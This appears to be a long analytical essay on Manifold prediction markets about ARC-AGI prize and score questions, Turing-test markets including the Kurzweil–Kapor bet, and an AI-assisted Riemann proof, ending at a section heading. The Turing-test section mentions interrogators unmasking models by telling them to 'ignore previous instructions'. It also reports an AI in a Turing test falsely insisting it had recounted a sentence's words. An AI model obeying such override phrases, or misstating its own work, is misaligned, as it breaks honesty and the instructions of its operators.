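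The price on Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* rose to 55%. Commercial progress and ARC Prize's commitment to run ARC-AGI-2 again in 2026 are more likely explanations than the 2025 contest, where the winner finished 61 points short. A copy of the Manifold page from February shows the price back at 46%.

The most detailed argument for NO came from an account that appears to be a bot, in the thread under Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* With eight months left, it put the chance of YES at about 12% and offered Ṁ45 to buy NO at 40%. It argued that the best entry under the contest's limits had scored 24%, and that even the best model without limits had reached only about 77%. It added that AI had failed for years to solve ARC-AGI-1, and that the organizers' announcement of ARC-AGI-3 implied that they expected the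 older prize to go unclaimed.

The last point was weak, because the organizers had promised months earlier to run ARC-AGI-2 again, and work on a new test is little evidence of how soon an old one will be beaten. The 61-point gap was real but dated from the end of the previous contest. Over the same winter, the best score without limits had risen from 54% to 77%. Contestants could expect better open models to build on before submissions closed on 2 November.

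### What would have counted as a payout

The bot's comment also left out a change in the prize. The published 2026 rules offered a $275,000 ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and a separate $150,000 bonus for scores of at least 85%. An earlier version on ARC Prize's site guaranteed the Grand Prize to the top score, with $425,000 for first place, because 2026 was the last year for ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. Under either version, the organizers could pay a Grand Prize even if the best team scored 40%.

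The market's description supported two readings. Its "primary rule" required a winning score of 85%. But if the organizers published a new test or altered the threshold, the "operative condition" became the first "public, binding commitment to pay out" the Grand Prize, or an actual payout. By the end of March 2026, the organizers had published ARC-AGI-3 and made the Grand Prize independent of the 85% score. A YES holder could have argued that the new rules already met the condition, or at least that an award in December would.

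But the primary rule still required 85%, and a clause about later changes would be an odd way to abolish it. The commitment wasn't clearly binding either, since ARC Prize reserves the right to award prizes at its "sole discretion" and to give more or fewer than planned.

This uncertainty alone could explain much of the difference between the bot's estimate and the price. Let q be the chance that the market would resolve YES after a Grand Prize award to a team below 85%, and assume that the organizers would make the award. With the bot's 12% chance of an 85% score, the fair price is 0.12 + 0.88q. A price of 45% implies that q is 37.5%. So someone could have agreed with the bot about the chance of an 85% score and still refused to sell at 45%. But traders may not have read the clause that closely, since the price was almost the same in February, before the new rules.

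### The 2026 results

The argument became unnecessary when four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the organizers announced the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. All the winning solutions are open source and can run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

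Faisal describes the 85% score as unlocking the Grand Prize, which was the rule in earlier years. Under the 2026 rules, that score earned a share of the $150,000 bonus, which the four teams split, and the Grand Prize depended on the written account. The Manifold market should still resolve YES under both parts of its description, because a team that scored more than 85% on ARC-AGI-2 won a prize called the Grand Prize before January 2027.

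| Contest | Version | Best prize-winning score | Best closed or commercial system known at the time | Grand Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 87.5% (o3) | Unclaimed |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 54% (Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro) | Unclaimed |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | Awarded |

The market's 45% has a Brier score of 0.30, better than the 0.77 for the bot's 12%. Traders were right to give little weight to the 61-point gap, though they still thought NO slightly more likely. The December 2025 price of 55% was more accurate than later prices, which were set after commercial models had improved.

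What contestants could fit on the permitted hardware changed fastest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It had twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips. Several AI agents separately write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry uses an open Qwen language model with 176 billion parameters.

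At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 176 billion parameters needs 352 gigabytes of memory, but four L4 chips have only 96. Because the model is a mixture of experts, Frieder's system can remove some of the experts and store the rest at three bits per parameter. At that size, all 176 billion parameters would take about 66 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the agents' working memory. Further training helps the compressed model keep its abilities. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together, which fits the organizers' view a year earlier that accuracy had become an engineering problem.

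Small models improved too. Faisal reported that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. NVARC had won the previous contest with 24.03%, but that score was on the private puzzles.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chen's open system was less than five points behind the best closed one on ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, NVARC had trailed Poetiq by 30 points. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the systems being tested on different puzzles, because the closed models can't run on the fully private set.

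The organizers plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed, although Tufa Labs won that part of the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%. GPT-6.2 scored 100% with added code, but it can't win the prize because the model is closed. A new market on "the ARC-AGI Grand Prize" would need to name the version of the test, since an earlier Grand Prize has been won but the ARC-AGI-3 prize has not.

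## ARC-AGI markets decided by cost limits and added code

The Grand Prize markets required someone to win a contest. Other Manifold markets were about ARC-AGI scores, which ARC Prize publishes. Traders in these markets disagreed mostly about whether a score counted if the system had cost too much, relied on somebody's extra code or run outside the contest, and rarely about the score itself.

### GPT-4o and 8,000 programs

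In 2024 the user Lonis created the Manifold market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, which required "public demonstrations" of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus solving at least half of the questions. In June Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, reported exactly 50% with GPT-4o from a corrected run, because his earlier figure of 51% came from a version with a bug. The threshold was ">50%" in the market's title but "at least 50%" in its description, so traders disagreed about whether the score was high enough.

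Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes the method. He gave GPT-4o each puzzle's grids as both images and text, because the model often misread colors even on an 8-by-8 grid. The text listed the position of every color, grouped touching squares into shapes and, if the input and output grids were the same size, marked the squares that changed. The prompt also contained examples of step-by-step reasoning that he had written by hand. For each puzzle, GPT-4o made about 5,000 attempts to work out the rule and write a Python program that applied it.

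Ordinary code ran each program on the puzzle's example grids and compared the output with the correct answer. In the small puzzle described earlier, where colors extend downward, a program that fills the whole column gets the first example right but colors one square too many in the second. Greenblatt's code picked the 12 programs that came closest, showed GPT-4o where their output was wrong and asked for about 3,000 corrections in all. The closest program got 384 attempts, the next got 288, and lower-ranked programs got fewer. Finally, the code ran the programs that got every example right on the test grid and submitted their three most common answers.

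Without revision, the method scored 37%. Revision fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures, which added about 13 points (0.63 × 0.2). Greenblatt estimated that, without revision, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and his simplest prompt 1.5 million. He tested the method on 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set, which gives a standard error of five points. Another sample could easily have put him clearly above or below Lonis's threshold.

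### Credit for the model or for the code

One trader, SashaPomirkovany, argued that this wasn't GPT-4 solving the puzzles. The trader would have accepted grids converted to text, detailed instructions, different prompts for different kinds of puzzle, and further tries after an explanation of the mistakes. But Greenblatt's code also ranked thousands of programs and chose which ones to send back for repair. It assumed rectangular grids, so a person would have to rewrite it if the puzzles switched to heptagons. A commenter under Greenblatt's post objected similarly that a human had studied the test and devised the strategy, then handed some of the work to GPT-4o.

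A trader, Sjeyua, replied that the script stayed the same for every puzzle and that perhaps no script a person could write would reach 50% without the model. Greenblatt argued that checking 6,000 random Python programs would find nothing, so GPT-4o must have been proposing programs close to the right one. He said he had spent most of his effort writing examples and making up for the model's poor vision. Engineers also rely on schooling and design software, and they still get credit for their work.

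Chollet describes such systems as program synthesis. The language model narrows a search that would otherwise be impossibly large, and the code checks the model's output. On this view both parts are necessary, so traders can't use it to decide whether "GPT-4" solved anything.

ARC Prize tested the systems on the public puzzles and on a new semi-private set. The scores, which it published in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, give some idea of what each part contributed.

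| System | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's code | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, the winning program from 2020 | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 alone | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o alone | 9% | 5% |

Greenblatt's code raised GPT-4o's score on the public puzzles from 9% to 42%, so it's hard to credit GPT-4o alone for the result. But icecuber, which searches through combinations of hand-written operations and uses no language model, did nearly as well on the public puzzles and scored only 17% on new ones, where Greenblatt's system scored 43%. GPT-4o was probably the reason his system could handle unfamiliar puzzles. The 43% also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o had simply memorized the public puzzles, whose solutions are on GitHub.

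Lonis ruled that hybrid systems counted, because ARC Prize's rules for the public set accept them, and that the score had to come from the public leaderboard. One trader had already bet relying on Lonis's earlier statement that Greenblatt's approach would count, so a reversal would have been unfair. Others proposed resolving the market N/A or at 75%. Lonis liked a comment supporting N/A, then said the like was accidental. A trader pointed out that the dispute was about whether this market should follow ARC Prize's rules, not about the rules themselves, and that the market's description didn't mention the leaderboard.

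YES holders won the argument about added code, but Greenblatt scored only 42% on the leaderboard. According to ARC Prize, his verified run used 2,048 programs per puzzle, about a quarter as many as before. He had found that each doubling added roughly three points, so using fewer programs would explain about six of the eight missing points. The leaderboard also allowed two answers per puzzle instead of three, a change that had lowered his score by two points in his own test. These estimates are rough, but they suggest the method worked about as well as he had reported. The leaderboard limited a run to $10,000, while Greenblatt had spent around $40,000 during development.

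A copy of the Manifold page that includes Lonis's ruling shows YES at 28%. In December, ARC Prize reported a verified score of 53.6% for a scaffold by Jeremy Berman that generated up to 500 functions per puzzle. Berman used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is neither GPT-4 nor Claude Opus, and o3 wasn't on Lonis's list either, so under the ruling his score and o3's couldn't make the market resolve YES.

Lonis could have accepted any system whose only language model was GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude Opus, provided ARC Prize verified a score of at least 50% on the public evaluation set. To exclude Greenblatt's method, the rule could instead have required the model to answer directly, with no outside code to run its outputs or choose among them. Either version would have been fine if traders had seen it before they bet.

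### A $10,000 limit for a model without a price

Greenblatt's own market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had more careful rules. It had separate answers for the start of 2025, 2026, 2028 and 2030. He allowed unrestricted use of commercial models and counted a method from the day someone first reported it. He would exclude systems that seemed heavily overfitted to the public puzzles, judging by their semi-private scores. He also set a cost limit "roughly in line with" the leaderboard's $10,000, but said he didn't know how to apply it to a private model with no known price.

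OpenAI announced such a model, o3, eleven days before the end of 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two results on the 400 public puzzles. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 82.8%, about nine puzzles short of 85%. With 1,024 samples, it scored 91.5% but used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize first put the cost of the cheaper run at $6,677. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied this by 172 to estimate that the 1,024-sample run cost about $1.15 million.

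One trader sold Ṁ477 of YES on the 2025 answer and admitted feeling "the mana punishment for trading too fast before reading the fine print". About three months later, another reminded Greenblatt that o3 had passed 85% only by going far over the cost limit. The 2025 answer resolved NO. Greenblatt had also lost some mana on o3 because he hadn't expected OpenAI to make a specific effort on ARC-AGI.

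NO was clearly correct, since the 91.5% run cost about 100 times the limit. If the cheaper run had solved nine more puzzles, the decision would have been much harder, because that run's estimated cost kept changing. ARC Prize repriced o3 in March 2025 using the rates for another model, o1-pro, and again in December 2025 using those for o3-pro.

| Price used for the 82.8% run | Cost | Under $10,000? |
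|---|---|---|
| First published estimate, December 2024 | $6,677 | Yes |
| Figure now on ARC Prize's page | $66,772 | No |
| 111 million tokens at $80 per million | About $8,900 | Yes |

The $66,772 figure is ten times the original estimate, apparently left over from the March repricing, and doesn't match the $80 rate ARC Prize says it now uses. Greenblatt could have avoided the problem by promising to use the first cost estimate ARC Prize published, or by saying that a model couldn't qualify until it had a public price.

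In another market, a trader raised the cost question in time. Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* (2025) was about whether AI would score less than half the human level on a new test within three months. The trader asked what would happen if a system passed that mark by spending more than the official limit. The creator wanted a fair comparison with o3's expensive run, so the creator chose to ignore cost and added this to the description. Once the creator had set the human level at 60%, traders knew that an AI score of 30% would count regardless of cost.

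The 2026 answer in Greenblatt's market fell from 91% to 82% between an early copy of the page and one from October 2025, even though models had improved. Someone still had to report a cheap enough run on the old public puzzles before the end of the year. Greenblatt had said he would also accept a score of 85% in the main contest if the method seemed likely to work on the public set, but that contest had switched to ARC-AGI-2.

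### The top score and the prize-winning score

The user Bayesian opened the market *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?* According to its description, the market was about the entry that won the contest's $75,000 Top Score Prize, which commercial models couldn't compete for, although the title sounds like a question about the best AI in the world.

The trader bens noticed the mismatch early and asked whether the market covered any AI lab under any conditions. Bayesian checked the contest page and said no, with the caveat that they might have misunderstood the prize. bens had bet NO on the broader reading, so the narrower one made the bet more likely to win. Someone also offered to buy Ṁ5,000 of NO at 50%, and later another Ṁ5,000 at the same price.

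The clarification stayed in the comments, and people kept missing it. In July 2025, after the olympiad results, one bettor reasoned that traders are too pessimistic about tests on which AI already scores above 10%, and hastily bought YES on ARC-AGI-2, which seemed the obvious example. The bettor grew suspicious because the price hadn't reacted to the score of Grok 4, xAI's new model, then read the rules and found that neither Grok 4 nor any commercial model that beat it could count. The bettor sold and called the episode "kind of embarrassing".

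A copy of the page from that month shows a price of 17%, so traders had probably already bet most of the mana according to the description. Some confusion still remained. When one trader posted news about GPT-5, another asked what commercial models had to do with the market. The first said they had assumed Bayesian was reacting to GPT-5, and that they saw no big improvement among the contest entries either.

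A companion market, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, split the same prize-winning score into ten ranges. In a copy that appears to date from about September, the ranges from 50% upward have a combined probability of 25.5%, while the yes-or-no market gave the same event, under the same rule, 16%. A trader could have bought YES for Ṁ0.16 and all the lower ranges for about Ṁ0.74, paying Ṁ0.90 for a certain Ṁ1, although large bets would have narrowed the gap. Some of the difference may have come from people who thought the ranges covered commercial models.

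The yes-or-no market resolved NO on 5 December 2025, when ARC Prize announced the winning score of 24%. The market's 17% probability gave it a Brier score of 0.03. ARC Prize's results that day also included Poetiq's 54%, so anyone who had bet on the best AI of any kind would have lost despite being right about the technology. After the resolution, a trader asked whether the market might reopen for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 a puzzle, according to a post quoted on Manifold. That cost is more than 35 times what the contest's computing limit allowed per puzzle.

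The title still said "Top Score" in October. Someone later changed it, and the resolved page is called *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*. That title would have prevented most of the mistakes if the market had opened with it, especially if the description had also said that scores by models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 didn't count. Bayesian should also have checked the prize's conditions before opening the market, since the description relied on them entirely.

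### Added code in the 2026 markets

ARC Prize eventually gave scaffolded systems their own leaderboard category, Model Refinements. According to ARC Prize, Gemini 3 Pro without Poetiq's scaffold scored only 31% on ARC-AGI-2 but cost just $0.81 a puzzle. Listing both scores shows readers how much the added code contributed, but a market creator still has to choose which score to use.

In April 2026 eapache, the creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, realized that the market's rules didn't specify whether models with scaffolds counted. Someone had reported about 80% on the public games using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and a fairly simple scaffold. The result wasn't verified, so it couldn't decide the market, but eapache worried that accepting such systems would reward whichever lab's model was used with the first scaffold to pass verification. eapache leaned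 toward counting only "plain" language models, but admitted having argued the opposite in an earlier market.

One trader replied that nobody could define scaffolding objectively and that the lab behind the underlying model should get the credit. Another wanted to rely on ARC Prize's leaderboard alone, partly because the organizers had said they wouldn't test specialized scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3. Using the leaderboard is easier, since eapache would otherwise have to decide how much added code turns a plain model into a scaffolded one. But trading had already begun, and either choice would change the terms of some people's bets.

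The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* accepted only verified leaderboard scores, but ARC Prize then adopted more generous scoring rules. The creator chose to use the new scores because the data needed to calculate the old ones wasn't public. The same AI performance could now reach 50% even if it would have fallen short under the old rules.

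## The Turing test markets

ARC Prize publishes scores that traders in the ARC-AGI markets could refer to, but no comparable organization runs the Turing test on new models. Manifold still chose the Turing test as the definition of AGI for the countdown clock on its AI page. The clock takes its date from the market "AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]", in which about 1,100 people have bet on the year when an AI could pass.

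Alan Turing described the test in 1950 as an "imitation game", adapted from a parlor game in which judges guess which hidden player is a man and which is a woman. In the version for machines, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both trying to seem human. The computer passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Turing suggested five minutes of questioning but didn't say who the interrogators should be or how much they should know. A computer that fools students for five minutes may not fool determined judges for two hours, and much of the trading has been about that difference.

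### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The best-known long version comes from a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet through its Long Bets project. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A three-member committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.

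The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", the people the computer competes against. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge chats by text with all four candidates (the computer and the three foils) for two hours each, a total of 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life stories. The rules don't require the judges to be experts, although the committee could choose some.

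After the interviews, the computer has to pass two votes. In the first, each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer human. In the second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. For example, a computer ranked 3, 2 and 3 has a median of 3, so it passes this vote if the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1.

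The second vote is harder to pass than it looks. At least two of the four candidates always meet its condition, and more than two can do so only if there are ties. A computer exactly as convincing as the average foil would therefore pass only somewhat more than half the time, and to pass reliably it would have to seem more human than most people do.

The rules also require at least three trials in each session without specifying how many the computer must pass. If it fools each judge 60% of the time, independently, it has a 65% chance of winning the first vote in any one trial. Ignoring the rankings, its chance of success is 27% if it must win all three trials, 72% if two are enough and 96% if one is. The committee, on which each side holds a seat, would have to choose among these thresholds.

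Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call a test early, but if Kurzweil or a committee member does so, that person has to raise the money for it. The foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

Kurzweil did not claim victory when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014. He found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

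### A pass in five minutes

In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators had picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Traders took this claim more seriously than any other. Two months earlier, Kaber and Bartneck (2025) had disputed claims that language models could pass. In earlier tests with two witnesses, interrogators had identified older models more than 90% of the time.

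The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), gives the full design. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI, and had five minutes to decide which was which. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the AI half the time.

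Some models received only some background information and short instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that people weren't just guessing.

| AI witness | Picked as human by undergraduates | By Prolific participants | Overall |
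|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if the rate at which judges pick it as the human isn't significantly below 50%. Meeting this standard is weak evidence for LLaMa among undergraduates, because with 108 games chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is stronger, since both groups picked it clearly more often than the real person. Its success depended largely on the persona it was told to adopt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

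The researchers later repeated the test with a fixed length of 15 minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. This partly answers the objection about time, but 15 minutes shared between two witnesses is still far less than two hours with each.

How people use the time also matters. In the five-minute games, 61% of interrogations included small talk and only 12% included questions on knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. A commenter on the forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* tried the public version and identified the human with two questions. The first was "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The AI answered 8 and, when challenged, claimed to have recounted and got 8 again. The human correctly answered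 9 and seemed annoyed at being asked twice.

That was a single game, and newer models count better. Still, judges with two hours could try dozens of such tricks and compare the candidates' answers. Jones and Bergen leave it to future research to try tests of an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for accuracy.

### Markets with looser definitions

In early April 2025, a trader posted the study under Manifold's *AGI When?* and said that only GPT-4.5 had passed, although LLaMa had also passed by the study's own standard. Another trader bought Ṁ150 of YES on 2025 while admitting that the criteria required tests of at least two hours.

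A trader who had tried the test online said, correctly, that it wasn't a high-quality Turing test, and nobody in the thread argued that the market should resolve. The trader also called the participants "not exactly smart", since anyone who picks the AI as the human more than half the time would do better by flipping a coin. That is unfair to people who each judged four games, against different AIs, without any training.

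A trader also posted the study under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, which had 316 traders and stood at 5%. The market's description requires a publicly announced system that can learn any intellectual task a person can, "learn quickly, and learn from experience", and doesn't mention a Turing test. The creator couldn't say whether the study counted because they had deleted their account, leaving more than twenty markets with the same criteria, one for each year.

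About three weeks before the study appeared in the thread, Daniel Reeves, a moderator, proposed that these markets adopt the criteria of "AGI When?". He thought passing a long test with expert judges was necessary for AGI, though perhaps not sufficient. He also disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO.

Most of the traders who replied disliked the idea. One expected the first AGI to come from a big company that trains its models not to deceive people, so a test of deception would resolve a year or two late. Another predicted that judges would use trick questions aimed at the weaknesses of current models, which would be useless two years later and which many people would also get wrong. A third pointed out that traders would end up betting on whether anyone held the test. Several preferred Reeves's alternative, an AI that could do a remote worker's whole job.

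The objection about trick questions is a good argument against using the test to measure intelligence, but it is much weaker against the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which is about whether a machine can fool people who know the tricks. Reeves's proposal was still undecided in mid-April. One trader wanted moderators without positions to rule, and everyone in the sister markets to have a say. Another opposed an N/A resolution because it could take back years-old profits. Even under Reeves's proposal, a five-minute test would not have been enough for a YES resolution.

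Two other Manifold markets had names that suggested an easier test. *Will a smart agent pass our Turing test by the end of 2025?* was at 33% around May 2025, as listed on the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. By July it was at 56%, and *Will the Twitter Turing Test be passed by 2028?* was at 54%, according to the related questions on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Both markets were still close to even three months after the study, so neither creator had accepted it as a pass.

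### How a market on a year pays

"AGI When?" is divided into one-year answers, from 2024 to 2049. A YES share in the correct year pays Ṁ1 and shares in all the other years pay nothing, so someone who bets on 2030 gets no credit if the answer is 2031. Traders who expect a later date can spread a bet over many years. The date at the top of the page is an average of the years, weighted by their prices:

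expected year = sum of (price of each year × that year)

The market's description promises the community's median prediction, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, but Manifold displays the average. If traders put 60% on 2028 and 40% on 2049, the median is 2028, but the average is 0.6 × 2028 + 0.4 × 2049, or about 2036, even though nobody thinks 2036 is likely. In spring 2025 one trader noticed that the probabilities for the years up to 2029 added up to 62% while the headline was 2031, and Manifold user Bayesian explained the calculation.

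The same effect appears in the more than twenty markets that Reeves wanted to change. In April 2025, their prices implied a 52% chance of AGI before 2029 and a 10% chance of AGI in 2048 or later. The median year was therefore 2028, while the mean was about 2032.

Traders agreed in the comments that the market resolves to 2049, its last answer, if no AI has qualified by the end of 2048. Reeves had been betting on later years without realizing that the rule needed settling, and worried that he would lose everything if the answer was 2051.

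The resolution criteria are much less clear than the payout. They are labelled a draft, cite the Kurzweil–Kapor rules and a Metaculus question as "proposed" standards, and accept any test of similar quality. They also depend on when a system "capable" of passing exists, which doesn't strictly require anyone to hold a test. If a model passed in 2029, traders could argue that an older model would already have passed in 2027. Chen's olympiad market had the same problem with "technical capability", but Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle it.

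In early 2026, one trader was 90% sure that the right answer would fall between August and December of that year, a prediction that nobody can disprove without a test.

### Why the expected year moved

Copies of the market page show very different expected years. The comments make it possible to date most of them roughly.

| Approximate date | Expected year | Total bets | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
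| Autumn 2024 | 2032 | Ṁ650,000 | Traders discuss OpenAI's new o1 model |
| Early 2025 | 2027, then 2029 | — | A trader asks what caused the change |
| Early April 2025 | 2031 | Ṁ970,000 | Jones and Bergen's study is a few days old |
| About May 2025 | 2034 | Ṁ980,000 | Traders discuss the 2031 headline |
| Between mid-2025 and early 2026 | 2046 | Ṁ1.1 million | No comments from February 2026 |
| February 2026 or later | 2036 and 2038 | Ṁ1.1 million | A trader links to an article of 2 February |

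If the table is right, the date moved earlier until the beginning of 2025, then moved later, jumped to 2046 and came partway back. The position of 2046 in this sequence is the least certain.

Disappointment with AI could explain a small part of this. In autumn 2024 a trader said on Manifold that they would push their timeline back by "a couple years" if GPT-5 didn't feel like a leap. But Reeves's own market, on whether an AI will pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test by the end of 2029, hardly moved. It was at 58% in early April 2025, 52% about a month later and 54% in June 2026.

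That market also shows that 2046 can't have been a sensible forecast. An AI that passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test would also satisfy "AGI When?", so the chance of AGI by 2029 in "AGI When?" should be at least as high as the chance of a pass in Reeves's market. But for the average to reach 2046, the years up to 2029 can total at most about 15%, even if all the rest is on 2049. A trader who noticed could have bought the early years in "AGI When?" and NO in Reeves's market, although different creators might have judged the same test differently.

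Thin trading is the best explanation for the jump. Between autumn 2024 and April 2025, people bet about Ṁ320,000. Over the next ten months or more, they bet roughly Ṁ130,000, about a quarter as much per month. The total of 1,100 traders, which counts everyone who has ever taken part, barely changed. The market had about Ṁ30,000 of liquidity across more than two dozen answers.

An early trader complained on Manifold that this type of market had no limit orders and that one person could swing the average if nobody was ready to push it back. At the time, 2043 was priced at three times as much as 2042 or 2044, and it jumped to 13% while the trader was writing. In 2026, one copy of Manifold's *AGI When?* showed 2036 and another, with the same comments, showed 2038. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 is enough to raise the average by two years.

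The upper limit makes such swings larger but can't have caused them, since it was the same in every copy. If anything, it lowers the average, because a trader who expects the test in 2080 can't bet on any year after 2049. The agreement that 2049 covers all later years may have had more effect. It was repeated in about March 2025, when the expected year was around 2030, and removed a reason to avoid betting on 2049. One trader immediately bought Ṁ10 of the 2049 answer.

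The vague criteria probably explain much of why the forecast date was still later after it came back from 2046. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* said that no tests were planned and that such markets would most likely resolve by Kurzweil or Kapor conceding without one. In February 2026 a trader posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence, then sold Ṁ163 of shares and called the market "fundamentally flawed" because somebody has to bother to hold a test and companies train their best models not to pass as human.

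If that is right, 2049 becomes the answer for "no test" as well as "no AGI". Suppose traders accept the 54% chance of a pass by 2029 from Reeves's market, with an average date of 2028, and think that otherwise no test will ever settle the question. The expected year is then 0.54 × 2028 + 0.46 × 2049, or about 2038. Other combinations of prices would give the same average, so this is only a plausible reading, but it shows how the date could move later while traders became more confident in AI itself.

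The traders probably exaggerated the difficulty of finding a model that would pose as a person. Jones and Bergen got ordinary models to do so using only written instructions. LLaMa's weights are public, so the organizers of a test wouldn't need its maker's cooperation. Lying consistently for two hours is harder than for five minutes, but nothing in the study supports the seller's belief that someone would have to build a "deeply misaligned" model to do it.

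### Manifold and Metaculus on the bet

Manifold's smaller market on the bet had 63 traders and stood at 60% in July 2025. It resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, so passing somebody else's test wouldn't count. Metaculus forecasters were much more confident. In October 2025, 525 of them put the chance at 85% on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, down from about 88% when Manifold opened "AGI When?".

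A separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), drew 175 forecasters and had a median date of 10 May 2029. Reeves summarized the standard as requiring judges with PhD-level expertise in AI and foils with PhD-level expertise in a science or technical field. The median date is only about eight months before Kurzweil's deadline, which is hard to reconcile with 85% confidence that he will win. The bet's looser choice of judges could explain some of the difference.

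The Manifold and Metaculus questions were about the same event, unlike the Kalshi and Manifold questions on the olympiad. Part of the gap may be due to Manifold traders' reluctance to lock up mana until 2029, since Metaculus forecasters stake nothing.

The protocol makes the lower number more plausible. To reach 85%, someone who is 95% sure that a capable AI will take part must also give it an 89% chance of passing both votes. A computer as convincing as an ordinary person would have a much lower chance because of the ranking. GPT-4.5 was more convincing than ordinary people in five-minute chats, so a better model might reach 89%, and Kurzweil's side may get more than one attempt. But Kurzweil could still lose the bet because the rule on the number of trials is unsettled, and Kapor's side has a vote on it.

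The latest known price in Reeves's market is 54%, from June 2026. The market had 985 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. Nothing public indicates that the Long Now Foundation had held or scheduled a qualifying session by late 2026. Both markets on the bet will have to wait for the final session in 2029 unless someone pays for an earlier one or one of the two men concedes.

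## Markets on the Riemann hypothesis and other open conjectures

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so a market on a conjecture doesn't need human judges to settle it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Several Manifold markets can't resolve YES on the proof alone, because their creators also required a journal article or an AI that needed no human ideas.

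The Riemann zeta function takes one complex number as input and gives another as output. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input that makes the output zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to this and six other "Millennium Prize Problems".

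### Checking 17 million lines

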